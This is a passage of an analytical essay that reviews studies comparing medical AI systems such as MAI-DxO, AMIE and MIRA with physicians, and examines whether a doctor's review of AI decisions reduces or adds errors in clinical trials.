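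A current UCLA trial fits this pattern. According to UCLA, it is testing whether ChatGPT and other AI tools can make research consent materials easier to understand. The trial does not test an AI that obtains consent. PlainTrial's *AI-Driven Consent Simplification Study* lists a target of 230 participants and an expected completion date of December 2026.

A more direct trial would randomly assign people who are considering a real study to a language model or trained staff, and give both groups the same test. Researchers already run similar trials without AI. In *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* (2026), visitors to a study's website got text alone or text plus one of three videos, and those who agreed to join answered seven questions about what they had agreed to. A trial of AI should also test the people who decline, since some of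 them may have misunderstood the study too. It would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the pass rate from 70 to 80 per cent.

Such a trial would not have to enrol anyone solely on the AI's assessment. The language model could conduct the whole consent process and record whether it rated the participant as ready to sign. A listed investigator would then talk to the participant, without seeing the AI's rating, and decide whether they could enrol. The cases in which the AI rated the participant as ready but the investigator found confusion, pressure or doubtful capacity would show what could go wrong if an AI obtained consent without a human present.

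## How good is AI's medical judgement without a doctor?

Emanuel and colleagues base their case for autonomous AI on evidence that AI working alone outperforms physicians. Many studies have compared the two, and AI did better in most of the recent ones. But a patient's care depended on the result in very few of these studies.

The design of these studies matters as much as the score. Doctors are at an unfair disadvantage if they can't look anything up. And a study that gives the AI a tidy summary of the patient doesn't test whether it can gather the information for that summary, which is a large part of the job.

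### Written cases

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, which they turned into step-by-step exercises. The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient, asks questions, orders tests and finally commits to one diagnosis. One AI holds the full case file and reveals a finding only on request. Another scores the diagnosis out of five, and four or more counts as correct because the patient's treatment would be largely the same as for the correct diagnosis.

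Most earlier medical AI received all the symptoms and test results at once (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026).

MAI-DxO has an existing language model play a panel of five doctors. One looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and another objects to expensive tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong at an estimated cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

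With o3 as its model, MAI-DxO diagnosed 80 per cent of the cases correctly, or 85.5 per cent in its most thorough version. For comparison, 21 American and British generalist doctors averaged 20 per cent on the 56 most recent cases. The doctors could not use search engines or other outside help, because they could have found the answers in the cases published online.

The version published in *Science* in October 2026 largely deals with this problem. MAI-DxO scored 83.2 per cent, compared with 36.1 per cent for doctors who could consult reference materials, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026). Doctors without references scored 22 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Access to references therefore raised the doctors' score by about 14 points but still left them 47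 points behind MAI-DxO.

The choice of doctors is harder to defend. A generalist with a baffling case would normally call a specialist, but Microsoft did not test teams of specialists. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether AI should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team. All their patients were also ill enough to be written up in a medical journal, so the study could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a serious disease in someone who doesn't have one.

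*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on cases from earlier studies and compared its answers with those doctors had given at the time. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, the model's median score was 86 per cent. Doctors with their usual access to the internet and medical reference sites scored 34 per cent. On six diagnostic cases the scores were 97 and 74 per cent, but with so few cases the difference was not statistically significant. In both tests the model was given the facts of each case and did not have to gather them itself.

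Another of their tests shows why a well-argued answer can be misleading. Physicians marked how clearly answers to 20 teaching cases set out their reasoning. The model got full marks on 78 of 80 answers, and senior doctors on 28 of 80. But the model did not list significantly more of the diagnoses too dangerous to miss than the doctors did.

Models are better at some stages of a case than others. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 written cases. The models did worst at listing the possible diagnoses and better at naming the final one and planning treatment. This matters when an AI works alone, because a disease missing from the early list may never be tested for.

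### Consultations with actors

Google has tested its medical chatbot, AMIE, in the kind of examination that medical schools use, with actors playing patients. AMIE had to question the actors itself, and each study compared it with primary care physicians. Except for the video study, the table draws mainly on the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 commentary in Nature Medicine.

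| AMIE's task | Model | Physicians | Scenarios | Outcome | AMIE | Physicians' result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text chat | PaLM 2 | 20 | 159 | First diagnosis correct | 78% | 66% |
| Text chat with skin photos, heart tracings and documents | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19 | 105 | Correct diagnosis among first three | 80% | 68% |
| Text chat over several visits | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 21 | 100 | Plan at first visit appropriate | 95% | 72% |
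| Live video | Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 100 | First diagnosis correct | 91% | 77% |

In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), the first of these studies, specialists also rated AMIE significantly better than the physicians on 28 of 32 measures, and the actors did so on 24 of 26. But the physicians had to consult by live text chat, which few doctors are used to, so they may have seemed curt or careless for reasons unrelated to their medical judgement.

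The 95 per cent for treatment planning also needs careful interpretation. Julie Jacko, a health informatics professor at Edinburgh, thought that many of AMIE's reported advantages came from more precise and complete plans, not from clear differences in clinical correctness, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. A busy doctor may leave an obvious step out of a written plan but still take it.

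The video study is the strongest of the four, because it used the most recent models and let the physicians work in a more familiar way. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) had one part of AMIE talk to the patient while another planned the consultation and a third checked the video and audio for signs of illness. Other physicians then marked each consultation against a 20-point checklist written for the case. AMIE averaged 83 per cent and the physicians 68 per cent, in consultations of about nine minutes each. Some scenarios involved patients whose complaint had already resolved.

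AMIE's lead was smaller when the markers counted a correct diagnosis anywhere in the first three. It scored 98 per cent and the physicians 90 per cent, but the difference was not significant. The physicians had to keep their cameras off because AMIE cannot appear on camera. The actors still tended to prefer the physicians for building rapport, but that difference was not significant either.

AMIE was much better than the physicians at guiding patients through a physical examination, partly because the physicians often asked about symptoms instead of examining anything. But it made some basic mistakes, such as failing to detect that a patient had moved the left knee instead of the right. In separate automated tests, it scored only 24 per cent on recognising tremors and 3 per cent on nystagmus, a rapid involuntary movement of the eyes. A trial of a drug that can damage the nervous system would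 need a person to look for those signs.

### Ordinary people and chatbots

Actors know their script and answer the questions they are asked, but patients leave things out and may not recognise good advice. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how much this matters in an experiment with 1,298 people in the UK, published in Nature Medicine in 2026.

Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios. Each participant imagined having the symptoms and decided what might be wrong and what to do, with options ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine.

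Given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3 per cent of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2 per cent. On both measures, people with a chatbot did no better than people without one.

A model's score measures only how well it answers once it has the facts. To benefit, the patient also has to supply those facts and recognise the right suggestion in the reply. As an invented example, suppose 70 per cent of people mention the crucial symptom, the model is right 95 per cent of the time when they do, and half of those who receive a correct suggestion recognise it. The overall success rate would be only 33 per cent (0.70 × 0.95 × 0.50). The transcripts showed that people both gave incomplete information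 and overlooked correct suggestions.

Bean and colleagues also used an AI to simulate patients. The simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results did not predict where the real people would fail. This is a problem for any study that tests a medical AI with simulated patients instead of real people.

The three models are now old, and none was built to take a medical history. A system that questions people methodically, as AMIE did in the supervised clinic study, should lose less information. Still, an ethics board should not accept a model's exam score as evidence that participants at home will know when to call an ambulance.

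### Records of past patients

Hospital records are closer to real care than teaching cases, because they are incomplete and not designed as puzzles. Language models did not do well on them at first. In *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations*, Williams, Miao and colleagues (2024) tested models on notes from 10,000 past emergency visits, asking whether the patient needed admission, a scan or antibiotics. GPT-4-turbo was on average 8 per cent less accurate than a resident physician, a doctor still in specialist training. It was too cautious and recommended care that patients did not need.

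Reasoning models did better. Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 and two senior internal medicine physicians the records of emergency patients at a Boston hospital as they stood at three points: on arrival, after an emergency doctor had seen the patient, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. Each listed up to five diagnoses from the same text. Two other physicians marked the lists and could rarely tell which came from an AI.

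In the final version of the study, published in April 2026 with 76 patients, o1 had the correct or nearly correct diagnosis on arrival in 67.1 per cent of cases, compared with 50.0 and 55.3 per cent for the two physicians, according to epocrates. That is 51 patients, compared with 38 and 42. The gap was smaller at admission, where o1 scored 79.7 per cent and the better physician 75.9 per cent in the earlier version, with 79 patients. The records at admission included the emergency doctor's own reasoning, so the AI was no longer working entirely without a doctor.

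In this test, o1 did not question anyone or order any tests or treatments. Gustavo Carneiro, an AI professor at the University of Surrey, objected to a press release claiming that the model had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, he described the task as a blinded second opinion, not real-time decision-making. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency doctors often have to decide where to send a patient and what to do immediately, before anyone can diagnose the disease.

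A German system called MIRA takes a history, orders tests, interprets the results and writes a treatment plan inside a simulated hospital record system. Its developers tested it on 574 past emergency cases from an American database, using GPT-4o and o1-preview as the underlying models. A second AI played each patient, using only what was in that patient's record.

MIRA correctly diagnosed 87.8 per cent of the 311 cases that doctors also attempted. Four experienced specialists scored 78.1 per cent, and a mixed group of specialists and trainees scored 71.1 per cent. The Decoder reports that blinded reviewers found no dangerous drug interactions in MIRA's plans, and that MIRA admitted every patient who needed to be in hospital. But its developers found that its care departed from best practice for a small number of patients.

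MIRA's result has three weaknesses. The cases covered only eight diseases. The database is available to researchers, so the models may have been trained on it. The doctors worked in Germany and may have been unfamiliar with American records. Bean's experiment also casts doubt on the result, because a simulated patient that answers from a tidy hospital summary is easier to interview than someone in pain.

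Microsoft tested MAI-DxO on 325 emergency admission records as well as on the journal cases. It scored 80.3 per cent and the doctors 46.8 per cent, according to ICT&health. The doctors' score is much lower than the 78 per cent of MIRA's specialists and the 76 per cent of the better physician in Boston, but the tests differed. The Boston doctors could list five diagnoses, while Microsoft's exercise required a single final answer, and MIRA's patients had one of eight fairly common diseases. Because doctors' scores vary this much between tests, a board should check how a study chose its cases and marked its answers before accepting that an AI is "twice as good" as doctors.

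### Live patients

The supervised AMIE study is one of the few in which a modern medical chatbot interviewed real patients and researchers compared its conclusions with those of clinicians. The study found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses. Evaluators also rated AMIE's conversations highly, marking at most three of 98 as borderline on any one criterion. Patients were somewhat less enthusiastic, according to Brodeur and colleagues. More than a fifth felt unable to rate things like their confidence in the care, understandably, since AMIE did not treat them.

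An earlier study, published in the Annals of Internal Medicine in 2025, compared an AI's proposals with physicians' decisions in 461 virtual urgent care visits at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. The AI, made by K Health, questioned patients by chat and proposed a diagnosis and treatment, after which a physician saw the patient and decided. Experienced physicians who reviewed the visits rated the AI's proposals as optimal in 77 per cent and the physicians' decisions in 67 per cent. They considered 2.8 per cent of the AI's proposals potentially harmful, compared with 4.6 per cent of the physicians' decisions.

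This is better evidence than any exercise with actors, because the patients were ill and described their own symptoms. But their complaints were mostly simple, such as coughs and urinary infections. The patients also received the treatment the physician chose, so nobody knows how they would have fared on the AI's advice. In both studies, a clinician still decided on the treatment.

Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will talk to MAI-DxO, and physicians will evaluate the same patients independently. EconoTimes gives no start date.

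### Eligibility

Research teams must make some decisions that rarely come up in ordinary care. Of these, researchers have tested AI most thoroughly on judging whether a patient meets a study's entry criteria.

*TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* (Kern, 2026) describes a system that sorts patients for a hypothetical early trial in pancreatic cancer. A language model extracts seven facts, such as age and liver function, from a short description of each patient, and fixed rules then classify the patient as eligible, ineligible or ambiguous. If information is missing, the system emails the investigator and reclassifies the patient after a reply. The investigator makes the final decision.

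TrialTriage classified all 90 test patients correctly. Five human reviewers, who each judged 30 of them, averaged 96.7 per cent, or about one mistake each. But the patients were fictional. Three AI models wrote their descriptions, each two or three sentences long, using the same seven criteria, and TrialTriage itself uses one of those models. The perfect score also came after a correction. On one set of 30, the system had at first misclassified more than half of the patients because its rules recognised "pancreatic adenocarcinoma" but not "pancreatic cancer". A doctor would be unlikely to make that mistake, and real hospital records offer many more opportunities for it.

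Better screening does not always lead to more participants. Kern cites a randomised trial of 20,707 patients in which a model scored very well on the usual statistical measure but had no effect on enrolment. Staff rejected 23.2 per cent of its notifications because the patients lacked clinical features that the trials required.

Another randomised trial, published in JAMA in 2025, had a better result. Researchers at Mass General Brigham in Boston divided 4,476 possible candidates for a heart failure trial between manual screening and screening by staff with help from a language model. Thirty-five people joined the heart failure trial from the AI group and 19 from the manual group. Together with the Cleveland Clinic project, this shows that AI can find suitable real patients, but not that it can safely admit them, since staff checked the candidates in all of these projects.

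### Doses, side effects and withdrawal

The best evidence on dosing comes from diabetes care. In a trial led by Revital Nimri, published in Nature Medicine in 2020, either an algorithm or specialist physicians guided insulin adjustments every three weeks for 108 young people with type 1 diabetes. Their blood sugar was in the target range 50.2 per cent of the time with the algorithm and 51.6 per cent with the physicians. This met the trial's standard for non-inferiority, meaning the algorithm was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance.

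Insulin is an unusually favourable case. Doctors have used it for a century, and a sensor shows within hours whether the dose was right. A new cancer drug has no such record when the first people take it, and any harm may take weeks to appear. For this reason, trial protocols already contain fixed dosing rules, such as halving the dose if a blood count falls below a certain level. Software can apply such a rule easily, but judgement is necessary when the rule does not cover the patient's situation. There appears to be no published comparison of AI with investigators on such decisions in a live drug trial.

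An AI's ability to judge whether the treatment caused an adverse event is harder to test. An adverse event is any unwanted medical occurrence during a study, whatever its cause. Suppose 30 of 100 people on a drug get headaches, and so do 20 of 100 on a placebo. The drug probably caused about 10 of the 30 headaches, but nobody can tell which 10, so researchers can't check the AI's judgement of each headache against a known correct answer. They can measure whether it agrees with experts, as some have done using past reports of side effects. But experts often disagree with one another, and an AI that agreed with them could also repeat their mistakes.

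For a single patient, stopping the drug and seeing whether the symptom goes away gives some evidence of whether the drug caused it, and restarting the drug gives more. An investigator may reasonably refuse to restart a drug that might have damaged someone's liver. An AI could judge the cause more accurately by restarting it, but this would put the participant at greater risk.

AI seems to have been tested least on deciding whether to withdraw a participant. That decision depends partly on a forecast of what will happen if treatment continues, which an AI might make well, but also on how much risk the participant will accept and whether any other treatment is available. Researchers could test the forecast by running the AI silently, with its predictions hidden from staff. But when the investigator stops the treatment, nobody finds out whether the participant could have continued safely.

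As of December 2026, researchers have tested AI on real patients for judging eligibility, with staff checking the results, and for setting doses in well-understood conditions such as diabetes. There appears to be no trial in which an AI's judgement about side effects or withdrawal took effect without an investigator.

### Outcomes and rare harms

On difficult written cases, AI alone now names the correct diagnosis more often than individual generalist doctors do, even when the doctors can look things up. Independent research groups have found this with several models, and it is hard to dismiss as an artefact of one test. The evidence on treatment plans also favours AI, but there is less of it. Newer models already outperform most of those studied, so the published scores probably understate what AI can do today.

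None of the comparisons with language models measured whether patients lived longer or recovered sooner under the AI's care. A correct diagnosis may make no difference if the illness gets better by itself or has no treatment. An AI can even do more harm than good if it reaches correct diagnoses by sending many healthy people for biopsies. If 10 in 1,000 patients have a cancer and an AI wrongly suspects it in 5 per cent of the rest, about 50 people will face needless tests, while the AI will find at most 10 cancers. The journal cases used to test MAI-DxO included no healthy people, so they could not show how often it would wrongly suspect disease in them.

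A model can also score well on average and still give dangerous advice. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes NOHARM, which tested 31 language models from 2025 or earlier on 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. In the worst result, the recommendations could have caused severe harm in 22.2 per cent of cases. More important for a board, a model's score on tests of medical knowledge was only a moderate guide to its safety.

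Studies of a few hundred cases are too small to rule out rare but serious harms. Even if reviewers had checked all 574 of MIRA's cases and found no dangerous drug interaction, the true rate could still be about 1 in 190. Comparing AI with doctors takes far more patients. If doctors seriously harm 1 patient in 1,000 and an AI harms 2, a trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

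## Does a doctor who checks the AI make its decisions safer?

An AI that diagnoses better than most doctors still makes mistakes, and the usual safeguard is a doctor who checks its decisions before they take effect. This protects participants only if the doctor catches the AI's errors and leaves its correct decisions alone. Discussions of oversight mostly concern catching errors, but a doctor who overrules correct decisions can do just as much harm.

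### How review can add errors

Let w be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and o the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Then:

final error rate = w(1 − c) + (1 − w)o

The first term covers the AI's errors that the reviewer misses, and the second covers the errors that the reviewer adds. Suppose a doctor corrects 60 per cent of the AI's errors and wrongly changes 5 per cent of its correct outputs. Over 1,000 decisions, the results would look like this:

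| AI's error rate | Errors the AI makes | Errors the doctor misses | Errors the doctor adds | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 80 | 40 | 12.0% |
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 45 | 8.5% |
| 2% | 20 | 8 | 49 | 5.7% |

Suppose a doctor corrects 60 per cent of an AI's errors (c) and wrongly overturns 5 per cent of its correct decisions (o). The doctor's review slightly lowers the error rate of an AI that is wrong in 10 per cent of cases but nearly triples that of an AI that is wrong in 2 per cent, because the more accurate AI makes few errors to correct and many correct decisions that the doctor might overturn. Review reduces errors only if the AI's error rate (w) is greater than o/(o + c), which here is 0.05/0.65, or about 7.7 per cent.

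The doctor's own error rate does not appear in the formula. A doctor who, working alone, would get a quarter of the cases wrong could still improve the decisions of an AI that gets a tenth wrong, because recognising a bad answer can be easier than finding a good one. Emanuel and colleagues expect a human who corrects a superior AI to make the results worse. That may often be true, but it depends on c and o and doesn't follow from the AI's superiority.

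The formula assumes that every decision is either right or wrong, and that a doctor who changes a wrong decision always replaces it with a right one. It also assumes that c and o stay the same as the AI improves, which is doubtful. A better AI's remaining errors are probably harder to spot, which would lower c, but doctors who trust it more may change fewer of its correct outputs, which would lower o. Finally, the formula counts all errors equally, whether the error is a missed heart attack or an unnecessary blood test.

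### Doctors with AI and AI alone

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half of them could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. Their median score was 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent, so the physicians gained almost nothing from access to a tool that outperformed them.

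The physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. Goh and colleagues had refined their own prompt for GPT-4, while five of the 25 physicians given access to GPT-4 had never used it before. Goh and colleagues warn against using the result to argue for AI without oversight, because clinicians had selected and summarised the cases.

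Doctors working with AI did better in later trials. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered questions about what to do for a patient, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the physicians with GPT-4 also took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to improve how doctors and AI work together. Their customised GPT-4 assessed each case, compared its assessment with the physician's and commented on the disagreements. The 70 physicians scored 85 per cent if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 per cent if they gave their own first, compared with 75 per cent without AI. The AI alone had the highest average, which the paper gives as 90 per cent in one place and 87 in another, but the difference was not significant.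 The new arrangement therefore closed most of the gap that Goh and colleagues had found, but the study didn't show that the physicians added anything to the AI.

The same pattern appears outside medicine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination did worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people, but it did better than either alone where people outperformed the AI.

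Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but the results for generative AI are similar. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, with only small checks by the researchers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better, people alone or AI alone. The second figure is less certain because few researchers had tested the AI by itself, so it rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons. The results also varied widely between experiments, so neither average predicts what would happen in a particular clinic.

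An ethics board should be careful about which of these comparisons it relies on. In *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026), 81 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed cases with and without an AI system. Their average accuracy ranged from 52.5 to 60.9 per cent without it, depending on their experience, and from 65 to 68 per cent with it. This comparison is a good reason to give doctors the AI, but it is not evidence that having a doctor check the AI improves its decisions.

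### Doctors who edit the AI's notes

In most of these trials, the AI helped a doctor make the decision, but a human-in-the-loop requirement often has the AI propose a decision and the doctor approve or change it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) comes closest to testing this second arrangement. A version of Google's AMIE questioned actors playing patients by text in 60 scenarios, without giving them medical advice. It then wrote a note with possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafted a message to the patient. Experienced primary care physicians edited each note and decided whether to send the message, without knowing whether an AI or a clinician had written them. Independent physicians then rated the notes before and after editing.

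The edits improved the diagnoses in 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. The AI had left errors to correct, since its leading diagnosis was right in only about 82 per cent of scenarios. When less experienced physicians had written the notes, the edits improved the diagnoses in 12 scenarios. The reviewers were therefore more useful when the first draft was worse, as the formula would predict.

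The reviewers were at a disadvantage because they could ask for a follow-up consultation but could not simply contact the patient to clear up a doubt. They also often shortened the AI's long notes, and a shorter note can be rated lower without the care being worse. The effect on treatment plans was smaller. Still, this is the most direct evidence available, and it is not encouraging for a rule that a doctor must approve every diagnosis. Review also took about 60 per cent of the time a physician would need for a full text consultation.

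### Automation bias

Automation bias lowers c, because a doctor who trusts a wrong output does not correct it. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, measured this bias in 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

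Physicians offered error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered advice with planted errors scored 73.3 per cent. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 and 76.1 per cent of cases respectively. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the errors lowered performance this much even though reading the advice was optional.

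The trial also gives rough estimates of c and o. Physicians with error-free advice still chose the wrong leading diagnosis in 9.5 per cent of cases, which suggests o is about 9.5 per cent. If the other group did equally well on its three unaltered cases, it must have got about 62 per cent of the altered ones right, which suggests c is about 62 per cent. With these values, review would help only if the AI was wrong in more than about 13 per cent of cases.

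This estimate probably overstates how often the reviewers caught bad advice. Some of them got the altered cases right without reading the advice at all. The advice was also wrong half the time, and people are more likely to look for errors when errors are common. A doctor who has approved 200 correct outputs in a row may barely read the next one.

Doctors corrected a much smaller share of the AI's errors when they reviewed routine messages. In a 2025 simulation, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-written replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the replies contained errors. Between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), so only about a quarter to a third corrected them. The physicians sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited. Most also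 thought the drafts were safe and reduced their mental workload. This study is more relevant to a trial with a chatbot that answers participants' questions than a study of difficult diagnoses would be.

A research team could test its reviewers before the trial by planting errors in practice cases. It would need about 100 planted errors to estimate c to within 10 percentage points, and a similar exercise with correct outputs to estimate o.

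### Good advice that doctors reject

Doctors can also trust AI too little, which raises o. At a symposium on AI in transplant medicine, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard described a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of them on a standard measure, yet its help did not improve their average accuracy. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, the radiologists gave the AI's output less weight than it deserved, known as automation neglect.

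Doctors do not always accept help with their own mistakes either. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians diagnosed cases alone and then again with an AI's suggestions. Each physician corrected between 35 and 47 per cent of their initial errors.

The largest body of evidence from real clinics comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reverses the usual roles by having the AI check the clinician. It uses GPT-4o to read the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but can keep their original decision.

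*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI support tool across 39,849 patient visits. Independent physicians rated a sample of the records and found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it, but the raters did not know which clinicians had used AI.

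*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial of patient outcomes at Penda. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for clinics and clinicians, the difference favoured the AI but was still not statistically significant. The AI clearly improved the clinicians' records, including the diagnoses and treatment plans in them. Most of the patients had ordinary infections and would probably have recovered anyway, which makes a difference in outcomes hard to detect.

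The trial is more informative about how clinicians respond to good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed 195 alerts fully and 573 partially, and ignored 232. Even if they ignored all 82 of the less satisfactory alerts, they also ignored at least 150 good ones, or about one in six. The experts considered the clinicians' response justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases. Red alerts only appear when the AI objects to something the clinician has done, so these figures overstate how often clinicians would reject the AI's advice in general. They do suggest that an AI is often right when a doctor overrules it.

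### What makes reviewers better?

A reviewer who has to approve an output every few seconds does not have time to reconstruct the case behind it. Penda found that the timing of advice mattered too. When the AI commented only as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, clinicians had often already explained the next steps and did not like to take them back. Penda therefore moved the comments earlier in the visit. It also chose a faster model over a more capable one, because clinicians would not wait for a slower answer.

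Clinicians may ignore an AI that warns them too often. In Penda's early tests, the AI flagged so many gaps in the patient's history that the company raised the threshold for alerts. At first, clinicians who saw the alerts still left a red one unresolved in 35 to 40 per cent of visits, about the same as colleagues who never saw them. After Penda made the tool more reliable, coached the clinicians and showed them how they compared with their peers, the figure fell to 20 per cent. Korom and colleagues found much larger reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors after this effort than before it. A hospital that only installs an AI and tells its doctors to check it should expect results closer to those of the first month.

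Doctors are often advised to form their own view before they see the AI's. This should protect them from automation bias, but it also makes it easier to stick with a wrong first idea. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered first. This result makes sense when the AI is usually right. The order may matter more when the AI is wrong, but the researchers did not plant errors to test this.

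The same trial found an unexpected problem with second opinions. When physicians pasted their answers into the system along with the case, the AI's supposedly independent analysis seemed to lean towards those answers, despite instructions to analyse the case first. If the AI repeats a doctor's mistake, their agreement makes both look more certain. A research team can avoid this by hiding the doctor's answer from the AI until each has recorded an answer.

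Explanations of an AI's output have a mixed record. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that AI helped people more in experiments where it explained its output, though those experiments may have differed in other ways too. In a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, the format of the advice made a large difference, but neither a standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses significantly improved physicians' accuracy. Explanations can also fail when the AI is wrong. A language model can produce a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis as easily as for a right one. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the AI's output did not remove the harm.

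A specific warning seems to work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 with planted errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the advice. The trial could not separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The advice was also wrong far more often than a good system's would be, so the gain in practice might be smaller.

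### Referring only the uncertain cases

A team could also let the AI handle the cases it is confident about and send the rest to a doctor. Rajpurkar proposes a version of this for radiology, in which doctors read the uncertain cases and see the AI's opinion only when they are unsure themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results in experiments where people and AI divided the work.

Suppose an AI gets 20 of 1,000 cases wrong and marks 100 cases as uncertain, including 12 of the 20 errors. The error rate among the uncertain cases is 12 per cent, which is above the 7.7 per cent at which the doctor in the first example starts to help. If that doctor reviewed only the uncertain cases, they would miss about 5 of the 12 errors and add about 4 new ones. With the 8 errors among the confident cases, the total would be about 17, slightly fewer than the 20 without review and far fewer than the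 57 with review of every case. The doctor would also review only a tenth as many cases.

Referring uncertain cases to a doctor helps only if the AI is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the 100 referred cases would contain only 2 errors, and the doctor would add more errors than that. The 8 confident errors also reach patients without review. A trial team would therefore want to refer some cases regardless of the AI's confidence, such as any involving a pregnant participant or an irreversible treatment.

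### Loss of skill

A doctor who relies on AI for years may become worse at reviewing it. The main evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to detect polyps during colonoscopies in late 2021. The centres switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared these unassisted examinations with those from the three months before the AI arrived. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

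The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned the skill. But the patients in the two periods differed, and Budzyń and colleagues could not rule out other causes, although they adjusted for age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, made the same point in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, which suggests the doctors mainly missed less dangerous growths.

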